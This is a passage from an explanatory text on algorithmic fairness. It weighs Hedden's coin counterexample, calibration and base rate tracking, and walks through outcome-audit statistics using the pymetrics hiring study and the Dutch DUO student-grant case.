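ProPublica called COMPAS biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants. That conclusion assumes that a fair system would make mistakes about both groups at the same rate. The impossibility theorem proves that the fairness criteria conflict, but it cannot settle whether this assumption is true. The conflict could mean that every imperfect system is unfair in some way, or that some of the criteria were never requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that almost none of the criteria are requirements of fairness.

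### A fair prediction with unequal errors

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a weighted coin at random. Each coin has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 9 of the 0.75 coins and 1 of the 0.125 coins land heads in Room A, and 6 of the 0.6 coins and 4 of the 0.4 coins land heads in Room B.

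| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

This algorithm fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists, including equal error rates, equal predictive value and equal selection rates. It passes only calibration within groups, because a coin labeled 0.75 lands heads 75% of the time in either room. The two rooms have equal base rates, so the impossibility theorem does not explain the failures.

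The argument runs as follows:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can fail a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The algorithm that reads the labels is perfectly fair.
3. It fails every criterion on the list except calibration.
4. Therefore fairness requires none of these criteria, except perhaps calibration.

The numbers are correct, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is always required. The dispute is over whether the algorithm is fair in a sense that matters for real systems. Hedden uses "fair" narrowly, to mean not being unfair to people because of the group they belong to. The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, and the labels are not proxies for the rooms, because people were assigned to rooms at random. No other method could be expected to predict better.

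Hedden also makes the argument without coins, imagining real people with perfectly calibrated risk scores who are sent at random to two rooms. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, even though nobody is treated worse because of their room. With thousands of people, a random split would rarely produce a large gap, but the argument requires only that one is possible. Hedden acknowledges that race differs from a room in ways that matter, since it affects how people live and which features they have. In the coin example, this means that race can influence which coin a person gets.

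### One threshold for everyone

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even. The same thing happens with people, and economists call it the problem of *infra-marginality*. Marginal cases, those close to the threshold, show whether a decision-maker holds both groups to the same standard. Error rates also count everyone far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same.

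Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that institutions should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They illustrate the cost of equal error rates with the data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. That threshold produces a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The least costly way to equalize the rates is a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper attaches these two numbers to the opposite groups, apparently by mistake, since it goes on to say that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.)

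A white defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can hurt both groups. White defendants would go to jail at risks too low to justify it. Black communities would suffer much of the violence committed by the higher-risk defendants the court released, because most victims of violent crime know the offender.

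A developer could instead equalize the false positive rates by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average score. This moved more Black defendants below the 25% threshold. The rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. At that point, the Black defendants whom the court detained were no longer the riskiest ones.

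A false positive rate can also fall when a group's situation gets worse. The pretrial program described earlier wrongly flagged 100 of the 800 people who came to court, or 12.5%. Suppose the police arrest 200 more people from the same group for minor drug offenses, and all of them get low scores and come to court. The rate falls to 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, although the program treats nobody better.

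Applying one standard may require using a protected trait. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cutoff holds women to a stricter standard. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for men and women.

The case for a single threshold depends on the risk estimates being accurate and on a mistake doing the same harm whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. Detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds. And if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the same threshold is stricter for Black defendants. They use arrests for violent offenses because researchers believe those are less distorted. A gap in false positive rates can therefore occur under equal standards,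 but it does not show that the standards were equal.

### Whether people are like coins

Nobody may seem to have a complaint in the coin example because a wrong prediction of heads does nothing to the coin's owner. Hedden replies that we could attach consequences to the predictions. Suppose each person predicted to get heads spends a night in jail. Among people whose coins land tails, 40% in room B go to jail, compared with 30% in room A. Someone from room B might call this unfair, but moving to room A with the same coin would not have helped them.

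Hedden also separates predictions from decisions and holds that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* similarly distinguishes systematic errors about a group from an unjust distribution of goods, which need different solutions. A court with a fair score might still have to pay for rides, change its threshold or stop using the score. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that predictive models must still meet standards of justice separate from those that apply to decisions.

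Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object in *People are not coins* that the example involves an unusual kind of prediction. We can learn about a coin by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot observe Dana's behavior in a thousand identical cases, so it has to predict her behavior from that of other people with similar records. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) accepts Hedden's argument but denies that it applies to most machine learning systems, for which equal error rates might still be necessary.

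Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers with a modified example in which a factory makes coins in batches. All the coins in a batch are weighted the same way, and the factory labels each new coin according to how earlier coins from its batch landed. The predictions now rely on data about other coins, but the error rates can still differ without any apparent unfairness.

This reply counters the claim that equal error rates are necessary because a system uses other people's data. It is weaker support for the claim that real systems resemble the example. Coins from one batch all have the same chance of landing heads, but people with identical records can differ in ways the records don't show, and the records may be less accurate for one group than for another. A court can't read Dana's true risk from a label, so unequal error rates may mean that the groups have different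 risks or that the court has mislabeled one of them.

Some philosophers defend separation, the criterion of equal error rates, as a requirement of fairness, and often call it *equalized odds*. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, counts David Gray Grant among its defenders. Grant revises the criterion so that an error is a mistake about what a person is like at the time of the decision, not about what happens later. If a coin labeled 0.6 lands tails, it was still more likely than not to land heads. By this standard the algorithm makes no errors in either room, so the coins are not a counterexample.

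This answers the example well, but it makes the criterion much harder to test. Someone with a low risk of reoffending may still reoffend, and someone with a high risk may not, so ProPublica's arrest counts do not show how many low-risk people COMPAS treated as high-risk. Counting them would require an independent measure of their risk. The COMPAS figures therefore do not establish whether the program violates Grant's version of the criterion.

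Deborah Hellman makes a weaker claim about error rates, based on the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If a system errs toward flagging people in one group and toward clearing people in another, it may be weighing the two kinds of mistakes differently for each group. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. Hedden notes that Hellman treats such a difference as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof. It cannot be proof because, in the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though the algorithm uses the same threshold in both.

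### What calibration can hide

Hedden defends calibration with the usual argument that a score should mean the same thing in every group, but he says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary for fairness. Calibration can also conflict with the idea that an algorithm should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only way to calibrate the scores within each room is to base them on the room. Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration and let the algorithm use group membership.

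Calibration is also weak protection against someone who wants to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by ZIP code and deliberately ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same ZIP code default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. But if Black applicants mostly live in ZIP codes with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including many who would repay. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people from certain neighborhoods.

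To see how well the tests detect this, suppose a bank lends to anyone with a default risk below 10%, and two ZIP codes have 1,000 applicants each. In the first, 800 applicants are Black and 200 are white. Within each race, 60% of applicants have a 5% risk and 40% have a 30% risk, so the average risk is 15%. In the second, 100 applicants are Black and 900 are white. Within each race, 90% have a 5% risk and 10% have a 25% risk, so the average risk is 7%.

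| | Scores based on ZIP code | Scores based on individual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 11% | 63% |
| White applicants approved | 82% | 85% |
| Refused, among Black applicants who would repay | 88% | 30% |
| Refused, among white applicants who would repay | 17% | 12% |
| Calibrated by race | Yes | Yes |

Both lenders pass a calibration test, so calibration cannot distinguish them. Comparing error rates would raise suspicion about both, even though the second lender applies one standard to accurate estimates of individual risk. The size of the gap in error rates between groups is informative here only because we know how risk is distributed in each group.

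Others doubt that fairness requires calibration. Fleisher imagines a city that uses an AI system to decide which houses need lead paint removed. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint. But because missing a case could poison a child and removal is fairly cheap, the system gives every house the maximum score of 10. The score is not calibrated by race, because a house with a score of 10 is more likely to contain lead paint if its owner is Black. Yet no homeowner has a reasonable complaint. A defender of calibration could reply that the city has made a fair decision to treat every house, and that giving them all a 10 is not really a prediction. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* also rejects calibration as a requirement, using the example of a job market where, because of past sexism, men are more likely to be qualified than women with the same score.

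Hu raises a different problem, which is that calibration doesn't determine what one person's score means. In Hu's example, a young white woman named Emily has a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, so it is unclear whether Emily's 8 means the same as a man's. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*: a person belongs to many groups, and their estimated probability may depend on which group is used.

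Checking more groups helps, but no imperfect system can be calibrated within every possible group, because we could always define a group made up of the people it got wrong. Hu argues that examples like the coins hide this difficulty because the people in them have no traits except the room they are in. An auditor can still use calibration to check whether scores are too high for women as a group. But calibration by race doesn't justify telling Emily that her score means the same as everyone else's.

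### Base rate tracking

Eva, who holds that it would be unfair to score two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, has proposed a different criterion. In Eva (2024), *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, *base rate tracking* requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 20% of one group and 40% of another miss court, the average scores should also be 20 points apart. Writing *m* for a group's average score and *p* for its base rate, the condition is

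*m*ₐ − *p*ₐ = *m*ᵦ − *p*ᵦ.

Perfectly calibrated scores always meet this condition, because each group's average score equals its base rate, but uncalibrated scores can meet it too. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 2/3 and 1/3. Everyone in the first group gets a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second gets 1/2. Both averages are 1/6 too high, so the difference between them still matches the difference between the base rates. Eva also considers a version of the condition that compares ratios instead of differences. These scores fail that version because they overstate the risk by 25% in the first group and 50% in the second.

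Eva argues that calibration is unnecessary by describing an insurer that gives drivers a risk score of 5% if they have good credit and 10% if they have bad credit. Young drivers have a true accident rate of 3.75% whatever their credit, while old drivers have a rate of 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. A score of 5% therefore means a lower risk for old drivers than for young ones, and a score of 10% means a higher risk. If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk. Eva concludes that the insurer is fair to both age groups.

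Hu objects that this does not help an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver. Doubling a young driver's score for bad credit is also hard to justify when credit does not predict young drivers' risk. Both objections are persuasive if fairness is owed to individuals, but weaker if the question is only whether the insurer favors one age group over the other.

Base rate tracking does detect some scores that satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. Suppose the bank that uses ZIP codes doubles its score for the first ZIP code, from 15% to 30%. A score of 30% then means a 15% risk for Black and white applicants alike, but the average score is now about 13 points too high for Black applicants and 3 points too high for white ones. Base rate tracking would reveal this exaggeration but not the original discrimination, because the bank's first set of scores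 was perfectly calibrated and therefore tracked the base rates.

Fleisher uses a case from Grant to argue that fairness does not require base rate tracking. A lender overestimates the default risk of some Black applicants, but only those whose risk is so low that they get their loans anyway. If the score has no other effect, the mistake does not harm them. It would matter if the lender also used the score to set interest rates.

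Replacing calibration with base rate tracking does not resolve the conflict with equalized odds either. Stewart and colleagues prove this for the version of equalized odds that compares average scores. Let *f* be the average score of people without the outcome, and *g* the average shortfall below 100% among people with it. A group's average score is then (1 − *p*)*f* + *p*(1 − *g*), so

*m* − *p* = *f* − *p*(*f* + *g*).

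Equalized odds requires *f* and *g* to be the same in both groups. Base rate tracking requires the left side to be the same too. Both can hold only if the base rates are equal or if *f* + *g* = 0, which means the predictions are perfect. Stewart and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to the ratio version.

For example, suppose *f* is 20% and *g* is 30% in two groups with base rates of 20% and 40%. The average scores are then 30% and 40%, half as far apart as the base rates. Equalized odds makes the gap in average scores smaller than the gap in base rates whenever predictions are imperfect but informative. A defender of equalized odds can argue that this protects people in the riskier group who do not have the outcome, while Eva would object that the scores understate a real difference. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weakened form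 of calibration called Spanning, which can be combined with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

### How people judge unequal accuracy

Much of this debate relies on philosophers' intuitions about invented cases. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed people about a hypothetical system that detects cancer in patients from two races, called A and B. Participants learned how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately, and how much training data each race had. They then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both races together. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B. The three systems were:

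- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
- 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, the system that preserved the gap got the highest average rating. Its lead was statistically significant over the system that was 83% accurate for both races, but less certain over the one that was 88% accurate for both. The ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly if the race with less training data had the lower accuracy, but participants more clearly favored keeping the gap if the race with more training data did, perhaps because they concluded that cancer was harder to detect in that race.

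Participants rated a system with 88% for race A and 78% for race B as fairer than one with 88% for both, which is odd because the second system is better for race B and no worse for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a system could achieve 88% for both.

The study is limited evidence about public opinion. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and only 85 met all the inclusion criteria. Tong and colleagues recruited mainly people with some technical background, through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups. They also used a statistical test for independent samples, although the same people rated all three systems. The survey questions were about overall accuracy, so the answers do not show whether people would accept unequal false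 positive rates when a mistake means jail. The results do suggest that people care about what causes a gap, but even a representative survey could not settle whether the gap is fair.

### Definition, evidence or neither

Researchers often call the statistical criteria definitions of fairness. Fleisher points out that this involves two assumptions. Auditors who fail a system for violating a criterion assume that every fair system meets it, and developers who train a model to meet a criterion assume that any model that meets it is fair. The coins are a counterexample to the first assumption for error rates, and the bank that uses ZIP codes is a counterexample to the second for calibration. Grant and Eva avoid the second assumption, because each defends a criterion as necessary for fairness without claiming that it is sufficient.

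Fleisher proposes treating the criteria as evidence instead. A gap in error rates is then a reason to suspect unfairness, but other facts can outweigh it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the gap would be in an unfair system than in a fair one. In the lending example, the gap in wrongful refusals was 71 points for the bank that used ZIP codes and about 18 points for the one that used individual risk. An auditor who knew the true risks would recognize 71 points as far too large for a fair lender. Without that knowledge, the auditor might suspect both banks or neither.

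Hedden's position is compatible with this, since a criterion can be useful evidence without being a requirement. Corbett-Davies and Goel are more skeptical of error rates, which they think reflect how risk is distributed more than how good the decisions are. Hu doubts that any statistical criterion can establish, without further facts, that a system treated someone unfairly because of one particular group they belong to.

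The evidence view fits these examples best, but it makes an auditor's job harder. After finding that a court's false positive rate is 45% for one group and 23% for another, the auditor still has to check whether the court used the same threshold for both groups, whether its scores left out useful information, and whether arrests measure crime equally well in both groups. If none of these checks finds a problem, Hedden would say that the gap is no reason to call the predictions unfair. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal false positive rates would still object, because people who would not reoffend are nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first group.

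## Auditing real outcomes group by group

An *outcome audit* compares a system's real decisions or errors across groups. It requires records of past cases but no access to the program's code, and most of the arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet. An auditor has to measure a gap between groups properly before it can count as evidence. The result depends heavily on which people are counted and how they are grouped, and a bad choice can hide a large disparity or create one.

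### The procedure

For a program that screens job applicants, the steps are:

1. Choose the decision to examine. The program's recommendation, the invitation to an interview and the job offer are separate decisions, and a gap may arise at any of them.
2. Define the pool of people who faced that decision, such as everyone who applied in one year. An auditor who counts only the people invited to interviews will miss everyone the program rejected.
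3. Find out which group each person belongs to, ideally from their own answers to a voluntary question.
4. Calculate each group's selection rate, and its error rates if the records include true outcomes.
5. Test whether chance could explain the gaps, and correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Repeat the calculation within each job, each site and each combination of traits, such as Black women.

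US auditors usually judge selection rates by the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from the federal guidelines that the EEOC now proposes to withdraw. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, a gap large enough to investigate. If an employer selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30% / 60% = 0.5.

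The ratio would also be 0.5 if the employer selected 6 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, but a gap that small in number could easily be luck. The *two-sample z-test* compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *s* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. The employer's gap gives *z* = 4.3 with 100 applicants in each group and *z* = 1.3 with 10 in each.

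With very large groups, a significance test detects even trivial gaps. If two groups of 100,000 people have selection rates of 50% and 49%, *z* is 4.5, although the impact ratio is 0.98. Auditors who follow the EEOC's approach therefore look for both a ratio below 0.8 and a *z* of at least 1.96. They should also compare refusal rates. A lender that approves 96% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.94, but it refuses the second group two and a half times as often.

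Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 1,000 jobs with no real gaps should expect about 50 to look significant at the 5% limit. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides that limit by the number of tests. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of reported gaps. The auditor ranks the *m* tests from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The auditor then finds the last test whose p-value is no more than 5% × rank / *m*, and reports that gap and all those ranked above it. With p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.027, 0.045 and 0.300, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor reports three gaps. The auditor would report four without any correction and one with Bonferroni.

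Gaps can also cancel out when an auditor looks at one trait at a time. Suppose a fraud program flags 10% of native-born men, 30% of native-born women, 30% of immigrant men and 10% of immigrant women. If the four groups are the same size, the program flags 20% of men, women, native-born people and immigrants, and the threefold gap appears only when the auditor compares combinations of traits. But ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and most of those groups will be too small to test, a common problem in clinical data.

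### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a company uses one program to fill two jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.50 (Black) | 4.3 |
| Job Y | 50 of 100 (50%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.83 (white) | 1.8 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 (55%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.95 (Black) | 0.6 |

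The program selects Black applicants for Job X at half the rate of white applicants, yet the pooled figures easily pass both tests. This is because three-quarters of the Black applicants applied for Job Y, where they did slightly better than white applicants.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants and another accepts 20%, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled acceptance rates are 68% for white applicants and 32% for Black applicants. The auditor would then want to know why the two groups applied for different jobs, since changing the program would not help.

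### Four million job applications

Pooling mattered a great deal in the largest independent study of a hiring algorithm, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

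Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's employees in the role being filled from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average it did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and employers were likely to reject them without further consideration.

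The company had already published pooled audits that found no problem, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
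| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Additional recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

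The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions tested, not of all 1,746. The positions in that 10.6% account for 26% of the applications from Black candidates because they attracted many applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but the paper's figure is a share of applications.

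Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the problem. For computer and mathematical jobs as a whole, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but 16.7% of the individual positions had adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only field with overall ratios below the limit, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The games contained no obvious information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. The study does not establish why the gaps arose, but a model trained to find people who resemble a client's current employees may have picked up traits more common in the groups the client had already hired.

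These results are strong evidence that the vendor's pooled audits were the wrong test, but they don't prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance, and they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They also didn't know whom the employers hired. A vendor that screens résumés instead of using games might get different results.

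Race was known for only 40.2% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they had to exclude positions with too few answers and could not count affected applicants who kept their race private. Their expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages are less certain because the gap could be larger or smaller among applicants who didn't report their race.

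The study also looked for applicants who were rejected everywhere they applied, a harm that a comparison of groups would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The real rates were still significantly higher than a more careful baseline that used each position's own rejection rate. The researchers then examined an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

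Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stored each person's game results for up to 330 days and reused them for other employers. Forty-two models also served more than one company, so some people who applied to two companies effectively had only one chance. To test whether applicants could avoid total rejection by applying elsewhere, the researchers used 495 models to assess 939 people. Each person received at least 52 recommendations. But in a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their earlier choices, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

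Whether this is unfair is less clear. An applicant who would do badly in all ten jobs should perhaps be rejected from all ten, and the study could not identify such applicants. The earlier experiment is also an imperfect comparison, because it covered only entry-level jobs and counted employers' replies instead of recommendations. The worry is stronger for applicants whom the games misjudge, because one employer after another repeats the same mistake.

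### When nobody recorded the group

Many institutions have no record of race at all. US auditors often infer it from names and addresses, using a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*. It combines the racial makeup of people with a given surname and the racial makeup of the area where a person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a neighborhood is home to 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents. Someone with that surname who lives there then has a 75% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

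Random errors in guessing applicants' race make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a company selects 60% of 1,000 white applicants and 40% of 1,000 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If the auditor misclassifies a quarter of each group as the other, the apparent selection rates are 55% and 45%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, which is high enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

Errors that depend on where people live can have the opposite effect. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the method relies on addresses to tell them apart and works best in segregated neighborhoods. Suppose a lender approves 40% of Black applicants from segregated neighborhoods and 60% of those from mixed ones. An auditor who identifies only the first group as Black will report an approval rate of 40%, when the true rate is between 40% and 60%.

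European auditors face a further obstacle, because EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. A Dutch case shows two ways around this. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a points system to look for students who claimed a grant for living away from home while living with their parents. Students got more points if they were young, in vocational education or registered near their parents' address. Staff then used the scores, along with instructions and their own research, to choose whose homes to visit.

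Reporters noticed that nearly all the students who challenged DUO in court had a migration background. The nonprofit Algorithm Audit then obtained data on students' origins from the national statistics office, as group totals to protect individual students' privacy. Its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin at each step, mainly using data from 2014. The points system labeled students with a non-European migration background high-risk 2.0 times as often, and staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often.

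Most of the disparity therefore arose after the algorithm had assigned the risk labels. If staff had treated students with the same label equally, the gap in home visits could not have been larger than the twofold gap in labels. But students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen for a check among those labeled high-risk, and 1.8 times as likely among those labeled low-risk. An audit of the scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that the work instructions may have contributed, for instance by excluding student houses, but it did not investigate the cause.

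Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse. Since they were 6.2 times as likely to be selected, visits to them seem to have found misuse more often than visits to other students. This could mean they misused the grant more, or that inspectors needed less evidence against them. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that a few talks with neighbors were sometimes enough for DUO to take away a grant, and that DUO lost one in four of the court cases students brought. The government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

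*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on students' origin. The study applied a clustering method to the 2014 data, which cover 248,649 students. It left out 34,050 whom DUO had not been able to score, mostly because DUO did not know how far they lived from their parents. The method starts with all the students in one cluster. At each step it takes the cluster in which the risk labels vary most and splits it into two groups, each made up of students with similar education, age and distance from their parents. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small.

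A method that searches for large differences will find some by chance. The researchers therefore built the clusters with 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction. They ended up with three clusters.

| Students | Typical members | Labeled high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | University students, usually living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
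| 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | Vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The researchers estimated the last column separately, after the clustering. They used national statistics on the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance.

The clusters match the group that DUO had treated worse, but this is a fairly easy test of the method. The points system used only education, age and distance, and the clustering used the same three features, so it was bound to find groups with different scores, even in a perfectly fair system. The method is useful for narrowing down which groups an auditor should investigate, and Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for human experts. It could not have revealed the larger disparity in home visits, because they applied it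 only to the risk labels.

### When rejected people's outcomes are unknown

DUO had checked the living arrangements of only 3,179 of the students in the data, and it had not chosen most of them at random. Algorithm Audit therefore could not determine whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. DUO had also checked a random sample, but that sample was too small to answer the question.

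The selective labels problem described earlier also limits audits of hiring and lending. An employer can use the records of the people it hired to calculate how many of the program's recommendations were right, but it can't calculate how many good applicants the program missed, because it doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have performed.

As one solution, Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, recommended in an interview with HR Dive that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants past the algorithm and see how they do.

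Suppose a program screens 4,000 Black and 4,000 white job applicants. It recommends 2,000 from each group, the company hires them all, and 1,200 from each group do well. The two groups have equal selection rates and equal positive predictive values (60%). The company also hires 100 rejected applicants from each group at random, and 30 of the Black hires and 15 of the white hires do well. Each random hire represents 20 rejected applicants, so the program probably rejected about 600 Black and 300 white applicants who would have done well. By this estimate, it recommended 1,200 of about 1,800 capable Black applicants (67%) and 1,200 of about 1,500 capable white applicants (80%). The difference between the random hires' success rates, 30% and 15%, gives *z* = 2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

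The experiment leads the company to make 155 bad hires. Inviting the random sample to interviews instead would be cheaper, but the company would then learn only what interviewers think of them. A bank would lose money on random loans, and a court cannot reasonably release dangerous defendants at random, which is why the study of bail decisions relied on differences between lenient and strict judges. In fraud detection, the random sample consists of people the system did not suspect, and the innocent people among them bear the burden of being investigated.

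Rare outcomes require large samples. If 3% of one group and 6% of another misuse a benefit, an auditor needs to check about 750 random people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Random selection also doesn't correct biased labels, such as those from inspectors who require less evidence to find misuse in one group.

After the Dutch minister of education abolished DUO's risk profiles, the agency was to check students at random, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Random checks end the unequal selection of students and, over time, produce the data that the auditors lacked.

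### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Most outcome audits begin after a system has caused harm, but Amsterdam tested a welfare algorithm for bias before using it. The city also compared the algorithm with human caseworkers and let journalists examine it. Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which welfare applications need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that its algorithm, Smart Check, would send fewer people to investigators and choose them more accurately.

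According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The label was whether an application had been "worthy of investigation", which the city admitted was partly a matter of opinion.

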